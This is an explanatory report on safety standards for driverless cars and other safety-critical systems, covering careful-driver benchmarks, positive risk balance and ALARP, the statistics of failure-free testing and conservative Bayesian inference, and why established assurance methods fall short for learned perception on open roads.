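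According to the government, a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The draft does not give the figures needed to calculate how much better. If drunk, tired or distracted driving made up 10 percent of miles and caused half of all deaths, the other 90 percent of miles would have 0.5 / 0.9, or 56 percent, of the average death rate. A careful driver would then be about 1.8 times as safe as the average. On these assumptions, the standard would require much less than the tenfold improvement that Diess dismissed.

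The UK government decided against a numerical target because Great Britain has no large driverless fleets to supply the data, collision records from some police forces are unreliable, and crash statistics arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The government expects that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will produce better results overall. Examiners can observe behaviour before a vehicle goes into service, and investigators can ask after a crash whether a careful driver would have avoided it. But a list of good behaviours may not cover mistakes that no human driver makes, such as braking for the moon. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, namely a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

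The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses almost the same phrase, taking a "competent and careful human driver" as its benchmark. Manufacturers must also show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Guidance has been proposed for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN commission that administers these rules. Under it, manufacturers would explain how they interpret the careful driver, and no single method would count as better than the others.

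The regulation is not yet in force. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported an expected wait of about a month. However, the United Nations' (2026) formal notice of 30 July gives the countries concerned six months to object. The draft becomes a regulation at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

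Existing rules use human performance as their baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, with the European Union's regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Unlike Regulation 157, the EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's operational design domain, so a car that drives only on motorways has to meet a motorway standard.

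### Positive risk balance and reasonable practicability

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government proposed a condition called positive risk balance, under which licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The German car industry has since adopted this criterion. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states it as a requirement that switching the system on reduces risk on average, and measures risk by the frequency of injuries and deaths.

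To estimate that risk before a car goes into service, engineers can divide driving into scenarios, such as a car cutting in ahead or a pedestrian stepping into the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the calculation:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × crash probability × severity).

If a car meets a certain scenario once every 1,000 miles, crashes in one of every 100,000 such encounters and kills someone in one crash out of ten, the scenario contributes one death per billion miles. That would be the entire allowance under a target ten times better than the human average. The result can also depend on which collisions engineers exclude. The safety integrity framework excludes collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and the system cannot prevent, so a comparison with human drivers is fair only if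 the human figures exclude similar collisions.

A related criterion, known by its French initials GAMAB, compares a new system with existing ones, whether people or machines operate them. Once driverless cars are common, a new model would have to be at least as good as earlier ones, so the requirement would rise as the technology improved.

British safety regulation often uses a different principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risks above a certain level are intolerable whatever the benefits, and risks below a much lower level are broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A fleet ten times safer than human drivers would easily satisfy positive risk balance, but under ALARP its operator could still be at fault for leaving out an affordable sensor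 that would have prevented a fifth of the remaining deaths. Jenihhin and colleagues suggest weighing the benefits to society against the risks in this way when desired safety features are hard to build.

### Does waiting for safer machines cost lives?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND argued in 2017 that society should allow automated vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting for them to be nearly perfect. A 10 percent reduction in deaths became the best-known threshold.

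Suppose human drivers in a country cause 40,000 deaths a year, and machines that are 10 percent safer could do a tenth of the driving. The machines would prevent 400 deaths a year, so waiting 15 years for nearly perfect ones would result in 6,000 avoidable deaths. The number would be higher if the machines' share of traffic grew during that time, or if driving on real roads helped them improve faster.

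Koopman and Widen agree that automated vehicles must reduce total harm, but they argue that this is not enough, partly because an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle which kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may not be acceptable, although it saves a net 900 lives. The pedestrians gain nothing from the technology. In Koopman and Widen's own hypothetical example, total deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

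Negligence is another reason a lower death rate may not be enough. If a company's cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death occurs because a car rolled through a stop sign, the company's cars are still killing people by breaking the law. Courts do not accept a good driving record as an excuse for running over a pedestrian, and Koopman and Widen want to hold a computer driver to a comparable duty of care.

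They also warn of a "risk subsidy". A new car may have automatic emergency braking that prevents many crashes and a self-driving feature that causes some. The car can then be safer than the average car on the road, although it would be safer still with the self-driving feature off. Goodall found something similar for a feature that requires constant human supervision. After adjustment, the estimated crash rate was 11 percent higher with the feature on than with it off, a difference that a comparison with the national fleet would have concealed.

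Regulators have adopted part of this criticism. A European Commission report from 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. The UK's draft principles rule out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. Goodall's hypothetical car would satisfy positive risk balance but breach the European recommendation, and whether it breached the UK principles would depend on what counts as disproportionate. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences.

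Kalra and Groves's argument is strongest when the only choices are to deploy a flawed car now or to wait many years. If regulators banned a car that saved 900 lives on balance, the resulting deaths would matter as much as those of the 100 pedestrians, even though the victims would be harder to identify. But those are rarely the only choices. A developer can often use a software update to fix a car that rolls through stop signs, or keep a car away from schools until it can handle buses. A delay of a few weeks causes far fewer deaths than one of 15 years, and it prevents deaths that a careful company should have foreseen.

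A 10 percent threshold also works only if someone can measure a 10 percent difference. Fatal crashes are so rare that a small fleet cannot provide the evidence when regulators first have to decide. Koopman and Widen add that focusing on total deaths could backfire, because if avoidable crashes destroyed public trust, people would reject even cars that are much safer than human drivers.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

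In a 2018 survey cited by Koopman and Widen, Liu and colleagues showed 499 respondents scenarios with different frequencies of traffic deaths and compared how many accepted each risk from human-driven and self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable, and about 100 times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable. The figures differ because they correspond to two thresholds in the ALARP framework, which are the highest risk respondents would tolerate and a risk low enough not to trouble them.

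British evidence is less numerical. In six workshops commissioned by the UK government in three locations, participants moderately supported using the careful and competent driver as a benchmark. They were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. In an earlier government consultation, 56 percent of respondents favoured this benchmark and 39 percent opposed it, but they were not a random sample of the public. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, although a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support.

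People's survey answers about accident rates may not predict how they respond to a particular crash. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over the victim and dragged them for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, partly, in Bloomfield and Rushby's view, because it handled the incident poorly at first. No comparison of death rates would have predicted that outcome. The survey is reasonable evidence that people want machines to be clearly safer than human drivers, but it can't establish that the law should require them to be 100 times safer.

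### Missed disease and false alarms

A diagnostic system acts when a patient arrives, so its errors are counted per demand. It can make two kinds of error, with very different consequences. Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina, can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects the disease in photographs of the eye without a clinician interpreting them. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

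The trial behind this decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The system had to exceed a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) of 85 percent and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) of 82.5 percent. It achieved about 87 and 91 percent, respectively. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and send about 81 healthy people to a specialist.

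Missing 13 percent of cases would put the system outside even the lowest band of IEC 61508, which allows at most one failure in ten demands. Doctors can accept this figure because the disease usually develops over years, so a later test may detect what an earlier one missed, and because many patients would have had no eye examination without the system. If errors in successive years were independent, the system would miss fewer than 2 percent of patients with the disease two years in a row (0.13²). In practice the share is probably higher, because whatever made a patient's eye hard to read one year may still be there the next.

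Developers can reduce missed cases by having the system refer patients on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose a more cautious setting raises sensitivity to 95 percent and lowers specificity to 80 percent. Among the same 1,000 patients, it would miss 5 cases instead of 13 but refer 180 healthy people instead of 81. That is 8 fewer missed cases and 99 more unnecessary appointments, so the change is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that trade because untreated patients can go blind, provided there are enough specialists to see everyone referred.

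A car makes the same kind of trade-off when it decides whether to brake for something that might be a pedestrian. But a false alarm can also kill someone if the car brakes sharply on a motorway and a lorry hits it from behind. So developers can't compensate for weak perception simply by making the car more cautious.

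## How much testing would show that the failure rate is low enough?

The most direct way to measure how often a system fails is to run it under real conditions and count the failures. This works well for moderate failure rates. For the low rates expected of aircraft and driverless cars, it takes more testing than a developer can do before putting the system into service. Statisticians can shorten the test by using other evidence, but the result is only as reliable as that evidence.

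### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in any one mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a death rate of p or worse, the developer needs a test so long that a car with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives

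n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without causing a death.

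| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A network rarely misses a no-entry sign (Pai's example) | 1 in 5,000 signs | 15,000 signs |
| No more reported crashes than human drivers | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| No more reported injuries than human drivers | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| No more deaths than human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
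| A tenth as many deaths | 0.109 per 100 million miles | 2.7 billion miles |
| One catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

The 95 percent figure means that a car as dangerous as the average driver would fail the test 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe. The test also rejects many good cars. A car twice as safe as the average driver would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of passing is only 22 percent (e⁻¹·⁵). Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

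### Measuring an improvement

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than ruling out a high one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take about 400 years.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers is harder still if the difference is small. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's, the required distance is

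n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where the two numbers in the numerator correspond to 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. An improvement of 20 percent takes 11 billion miles to demonstrate, and one of 5 percent takes 215 billion. The 10 percent threshold for early deployment would require 51 billion.

Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because the death rate for human drivers is uncertain and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

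In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones criticized the assumption of a 100-car fleet. He called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before regulators allow mass operation. Jones's arithmetic is correct, but a fleet of 100,000 cars exists only after someone has decided that the cars are safe enough. The mileage of today's robotaxis is valuable because data from large fleets can show in retrospect whether the failure rate was low enough, but such data can't show this for a new design.

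### An even chance of lasting as long again

The same difficulty appears in predicting how long a system will continue to work. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing.

At the start, this observer gives every possible failure rate λ the same weight. After t₀ hours, each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a program with that rate would have survived so long. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all these rates gives

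t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 95 percent chance of running for at least another 53. To have an even chance of running for 10⁹ hours without failure, it must already have done so for 10⁹ hours. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about 115,000 years, or more than a century if 1,000 copies run in parallel.

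Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 with a different argument. They considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Ten copies running at once would take about 114,000 years to produce the first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. One failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

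Systems that rarely receive input are an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure falls to 16 days. This helps explain why testing can provide more evidence about a nuclear shutdown system than about flight controls, which process ten inputs a second. In practice, testing takes longer than this, because slower systems usually need more time to process each input and someone has to check every answer.

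### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually test a program, fix whatever fails and test again, rather than run it unchanged for years. They can try to extrapolate from the improvement with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the times between successive failures.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They estimated that reaching the level required for flight software would mean removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

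Testing has diminishing returns because it tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command system for which the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these faults barely improves reliability, and the fix could introduce a worse fault.

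### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have analysed its design, run simulations and tested its parts. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the results of road tests. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the road tests, and updates it with the results.

A full prior requires assessors to say how likely every possible failure rate is, and they rarely have grounds for doing so. Many choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds unjustified assumptions. These assumptions can determine the answer when there are no failures or only one, though data from hundreds of failures would outweigh them.

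Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor makes only the limited statement that they can defend, namely their confidence θ that the death rate X is no higher than an engineering goal ε:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ.

Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement. CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that X is no higher than p.

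For a test without failures, the worst prior has just two points. It places the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because the hardest unsafe car to detect is one that only narrowly misses the claimed bound. Bayes' theorem then gives the assessor's confidence after n miles without a death:

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

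Solving for n, with p and ε both very small, gives

n ≈ ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε).

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the developers aim for a car 100 times as safe as the average driver (ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) but claim only that it is at least as safe as the average driver (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). The table shows how many miles the car must drive without a death to give 95 percent confidence in that claim.

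| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | 0 |

An assessor who is 90 percent confident in the car before the test needs 69 million miles of testing to reach 95 percent confidence, a quarter of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Confidence of 90 percent corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent to odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. An assessor who starts at 10 percent needs the odds to improve by a factor of 171, and would be only 19 percent confident after the same 69 million miles.

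The last row requires no test miles because anyone who is already 95 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver must be at least as sure that it is no worse. The reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior confidence, and the developers need good reasons for that confidence.

With this prior, the assessor also can't use CBI to claim a rate below ε, however far the car drives without a death, because they stated no beliefs about rates below ε. The method is practical for less demanding uses. To show that an inspection robot fails less than once in 1,000 miles, an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that it meets a goal ten times stricter needs about 830 miles without failure, compared with 3,000 under the simple rule.

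### How to earn the prior confidence

One source of prior confidence is the record of earlier systems that the same team built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for it. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor initially knew nothing about it, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Eight successes out of eight would give exactly the 90 percent in the example. But each success requires showing that a car meets the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, which by the simple rule takes 27 billion miles without a death. No developer has even one such record. The new car would also have to be similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

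Analyzing the design is more promising. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing the prior on separate safety subsystems that do something simple, such as stopping the car, without machine learning. Engineers can verify these subsystems with conventional methods, then check what fraction of similarly verified systems later turned out to have no safety faults.

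Bloomfield and Rushby argue that airliners are safe because manufacturers and regulators examine the design and construction until they have strong reasons to believe that these contain few or no faults, and testing supports that belief. Littlewood and Strigini were less satisfied. In their view, aviation's software standards require rigorous work as a substitute for demonstrating the failure probability that regulators want, which nobody can do. The good record of past aircraft supports Bloomfield and Rushby, but as Strigini pointed out in comments from 2025, a regulator still has to decide whether a new type will be as safe as most earlier ones or will be one of the rare types that kill many people before engineers find the fault.

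Under 1991 guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite, British nuclear regulators never let plant designers assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers had to add separate protection if the plant needed a lower failure rate. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without failure, which is a feasible test.

The main obstacle for driverless cars is that they rely heavily on neural networks, which do not allow this kind of analysis. Zhao and colleagues admitted in 2019 that nobody knew how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the level of safety people want from these cars.

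### What one death does to the numbers

A single failure increases the required distance much more under CBI than under the simple rule. The table gives the distances needed for 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe as the average driver. The figures for one death come from solving the same equations with one failure included.

| Method | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
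| CBI, 90 percent prior confidence | 69 million miles | 1.56 billion miles |
| CBI, 10 percent prior confidence | 476 million miles | 1.96 billion miles |

An assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs more than 20 times as many miles after one death as after none, because the death changes which prior is the worst case. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can always burst. In a test without deaths, the worst case is that a good car has a rate of exactly ε. After a death, the worst case is that a good car has a rate close to that minimum. Such a car would almost never have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence that the tested car is not a good one.

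The result depends heavily on the assumed minimum. If the assessor could justify a minimum equal to ε, the distance required after one death would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 500 million. This gives developers a reason to estimate the burst-tyre rate properly, though few people would expect it to matter so much.

A company whose car has killed someone can attribute the death to bad luck and continue the test. It can also redesign the car, but then the miles it has already driven only measure the failure rate of the old design.

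### Justifying one year at a time

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend bootstrapping, which reduces the evidence needed at the start. An aircraft type has to avoid a catastrophic condition for about 10⁹ hours, but those hours are spread over decades. In the first year, the few aircraft in service might fly 10⁵ hours in total. The manufacturer initially justifies only that year of flight, then uses the experience from it to justify the next.

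Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that with strong prior confidence, n hours without failure justify expecting another 10n. Justifying the first year of operation would then take only 10⁴ hours of testing. Here too, the prior contributes far more than the test. If the assessor is 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, the chance of 10n hours without failure is at least 95 percent with no test at all. After the test, the chance of another 10n hours is about 96 percent, even if the possible faults have the least favourable failure rate. If the prior confidence were only 50 percent, the chance after the test would be about 60 percent.

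Without prior confidence, bootstrapping would be reckless. If a fleet's mileage doubles every year, it drives about as far each year as in all previous years combined. By Littlewood and Strigini's result, an observer with no other evidence would give the fleet only an even chance of completing each new year without a failure. Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence, but objects that it exposes early users to more risk.

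Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but they consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and falls with experience. But a 95 percent chance of getting through 10⁵ hours without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 500 times the aircraft limit. To protect its first passengers as well as its later ones, a manufacturer would need much stronger evidence than that, and with cars, pedestrians would share the early risk.

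Bootstrapping also assumes that nothing fails. For cases where something does, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop. In this model, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. Aviation regulators require prompt incident reports for this reason, and can ground a fleet while engineers look for the cause.

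### When failures come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that failures are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why they may not be. A car may drive into conditions that it handles badly and stay in them for a while. One failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause another. Bad weather can make every task harder at once.

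A failure-free test is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures come in clusters. If failures occur in bursts of ten on average, a system with a given failure rate has a tenth as many bursts as it would have single failures, so the test has to be ten times as long to provide the same evidence.

Salako and Zhao extended CBI to assessors who doubt that failures are independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes far too optimistic. They also found that if the assessor's prior confidence is too low, a long test without failures can eventually reduce that confidence. This happens because a very long record without failures has two possible explanations. The system may be good, or it may be a bad one that fails in rare, long bursts and has not yet had its first. Even a good system should fail occasionally, so the second explanation becomes more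 likely as the record grows. A single isolated failure followed by normal operation would be evidence against long bursts, which is why Salako and Zhao found cases where a few failures justify more confidence than none.

### When the roads change

Test miles are evidence about future miles only if the two are similar. For example, a car might cause 2 deaths per billion miles on motorways and 34 in cities. If 90 percent of its test miles are on motorways, it will average about 5 deaths per billion miles in testing and appear twice as safe as a human driver. In a service that divides its miles equally between motorways and cities, it will average 18 and be more dangerous than a human driver.

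*CUBICS* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating a separate failure probability for each driving situation. Assessors can then combine these probabilities according to how common each situation is, but there is less evidence for each estimate.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a fleet that collected its evidence in autumn and winter and must now operate in spring and summer. An assessor may have good reasons to believe that the new conditions are no worse. The proposed method adds that belief to CBI as a further constraint, so the assessor can still use the older evidence and the fleet needs to drive fewer new miles.

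Strigini accepts Koopman's point that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging car on unchanging roads, but he still finds the calculations useful as a best case. A company's safety claim is certainly too optimistic if its evidence would be too weak even if nothing changed.

### When the software changes

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, state that test miles support a reliability claim only if they all come from the same version of the software. Driverless cars receive frequent software updates, and this rule, applied strictly, would reset the mileage count to zero after each one.

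Few engineers believe that a minor update makes all previous experience worthless, but it is hard to say how much of it still applies. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The only way they saw to rule out such harm was to run the new version for a long time. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues proposed treating the failure rates before and after a change as two separate unknowns. The assessor then states how confident they are that the change did not raise the failure rate.

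Suppose the old version's record justifies 95 percent confidence that its death rate is low enough, and engineers are 90 percent confident that the update has not made it worse. The probability that at least one of these beliefs is wrong could be up to 5 + 10 = 15 percent, so the guaranteed confidence in the new version is only 85 percent. A second update of the same kind would reduce it to 75 percent. If the engineers could justify 99.9 percent confidence in each update, a year of monthly updates would reduce the guaranteed confidence by only 1.2 percentage points. Regression tests, which check that a new version still handles old situations correctly, can help justify such figures, but they don't cover situations that nobody has recorded.

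*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises newer forms of CBI that use evidence of safe operation from before a change to support claims about the new version. Researchers are still developing these methods, which can strengthen a claim when there is little data on the new version, but require either a justified belief that the change was an improvement or prior confidence that the software has no faults.

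Salako and Muhammad's own study is about the quality of the records kept on a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They found that if a log only counts the monitor's failures, without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even assessors who try to interpret it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log that separates the two is hard to produce, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether there would have been a crash otherwise.

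### Why disengagement counts mislead

Deaths are so rare that people have usually counted a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands over control. California has required companies that test on its public roads to report disengagements. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the best company's rate fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019.

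The rapidly improving disengagement rate cannot be compared directly with American drivers' rate of roughly 5 crashes per million miles, because not every disengagement prevents a crash. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened, and that the rest were precautions.

Bloomfield and colleagues list several ways the disengagement rate can fall without the car becoming safer. A company may move its tests from city streets to motorways, or change the threshold at which the software hands over control. Some companies leave out disengagements they consider unnecessary. Drivers may also intervene less as they come to trust the car. Zhao and colleagues warn that this last effect is dangerous, because better software can make drivers slower to notice the mistakes that remain. Publishing the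 figures as a safety ranking would also reward companies whose drivers hesitate to intervene.

Zhao and colleagues (2019) fitted eight reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data, which contained 528 disengagements. Several models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic until the researchers used the models' past errors to correct them. By the best estimate after this correction, Waymo's cars had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

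Such forecasts can help a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject them as evidence of safety. A growth model extends the past trend, so if the latest update has made the car much worse, the forecast will not change until failures occur. A company with complete logs can estimate crashes from its disengagements by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation.

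## Why do established safety methods fall short in open environments?

A feasible amount of testing can support a claim of a very low failure rate only if engineers already have good reasons to expect one. For aircraft and railways, those reasons come from a design process that works from known requirements down to code and back up. Each step depends on assumptions about the machine or its surroundings, and most of these assumptions fail for a car that has learned to recognise objects from examples and drives on public streets.

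### How conventional software earns confidence

The process usually follows the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. On the left arm of the V, engineers break the system's requirements down into component specifications and then write the code. On the right arm, they test the components, then groups of components and finally the complete system, each against the matching level on the left.

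Engineers start with hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong. In HAZOP, a common method, they ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. On a metro train, for example, a late command to lock the doors could let a passenger fall out, so the engineers add a device that keeps the doors locked whenever the train moves. This device could trap passengers in a fire, so they add an emergency release. The release creates a new hazard because someone may pull it between stations. The engineers repeat the analysis until the remaining risk is acceptable.

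Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checks that follow into three. The check of intent tests whether the specification satisfies the requirements. A specification to lock the doors whenever the wheels turn is inadequate, because if the wheels stop turning on wet rails, the train can slide into a station with its doors free to open. The check of correctness tests whether the code meets the specification. The check of innocuity tests whether anything else in the program could do harm. For example, programmers who need one function often install a whole library, and they have to show that the rest of it can't unlock the doors.

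The sliding train shows how much safety depends on assumptions about the environment. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these assumptions are often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the work. A metro operator can change the environment to fit the assumptions, for instance by fencing the track, but the developer of a driverless car has to accept the streets as they are.

### Which assumptions fail

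| Step | What engineers assume | What goes wrong with learned perception on open roads |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They can state them all at the start | Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels |
| Decomposition | Correct parts make a correct whole | Other road users are part of the whole |
| Hazard analysis | They can list what may go wrong | New situations keep appearing |
| Intent | The specification covers every circumstance | Training examples replace the specification |
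| Correctness | They can compare the code with the specification | The behaviour lies in millions of learned numbers |
| Innocuity | They can find the parts that serve no requirement | No learned number belongs to a single requirement |

Perception software needs a more precise requirement than "do not hit pedestrians", and nobody has a definition of a pedestrian that covers people who are pushing prams, carrying ladders or lying in the road. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear requirements a "significant bottleneck" for verification.

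Developers work around the problem by training a network on examples. They hope that if the network is right about these, it will also be right about similar scenes, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no strong method can guarantee this. The examples may also be mislabeled, because there are so many that developers often use another AI system to label them.

Engineers can't fill the gap by inspecting the network. In the door controller, they can find the line of code that reads the speed, but a network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights, each adjusted in training and meaning little on its own. Researchers have linked some clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this falls well short of the understanding assurance requires.

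Sifakis and Harel suggest a partial solution called relative verification, in which engineers assume that the learned parts of the car are correct and prove that the conventional parts are then correct too. Such a proof can rule out faults in the planning software, but it can't rule out the car failing to detect a cyclist.

Sifakis and Harel consider the V-model unrealistic even for complex systems without autonomy, because engineers usually modify existing products and revise the requirements as they go. The model works best for systems like metro doors, which do one thing in surroundings that hardly change.

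### Four correct cars at a junction

The assumption that correct parts make a correct whole can fail even in systems without machine learning. Sifakis and Harel use the example of a four-way stop. If the rule there is to give way to the car on the right, and four cars arrive together, each has another on its right. When they all follow the rule, none of them can go.

The deadlock occurs only with four cars. If three arrive together, one has an empty road on its right and goes first. A developer could therefore test the software with one, two and three cars, find no fault and release a fleet that can block a junction. Human drivers resolve the deadlock with a wave of the hand. Engineers could resolve it by making each car wait for a random time and then edge forward, but they have to anticipate it first.

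Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, as opposed to a component failure, and attribute many of the worst recent technological disasters to such failures, which a faulty component sometimes sets off. With driverless cars, the number of interacting vehicles also changes from moment to moment. Sifakis and Harel conclude that formally verifying the overall behaviour of such a system is not feasible, because the standard techniques run into undecidable problems (ones that no algorithm can solve in every case) when the number of components is not fixed.

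### Listing what can go wrong

Hazard analysis has worked well for aircraft and factories, and engineers have tried to extend it to cars. Sifakis and Harel cite two attempts. In 2007 the US road safety agency sorted the situations that precede crashes into 37 types. Many are hard to analyse because they begin with an unpredictable action by a person or an animal. In 2017 Abdulkhaleq and colleagues applied STPA, a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts, to fully automated driving. They found 176 hazards in nine categories.

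Engineers could handle lists of this length if hazards occurred one at a time, but 176 hazards form 15,400 pairs and 893,200 groups of three. Many of these combinations are impossible or harmless, but engineers still have to work out which. The conventional remedy is to give every hazard its own means of detection, containment and recovery, which Sifakis and Harel consider generally prohibitive for autonomous systems. They would do this only for hazards that are easy to describe, such as an electrical fault, and handle the rest with checks while the car is running.

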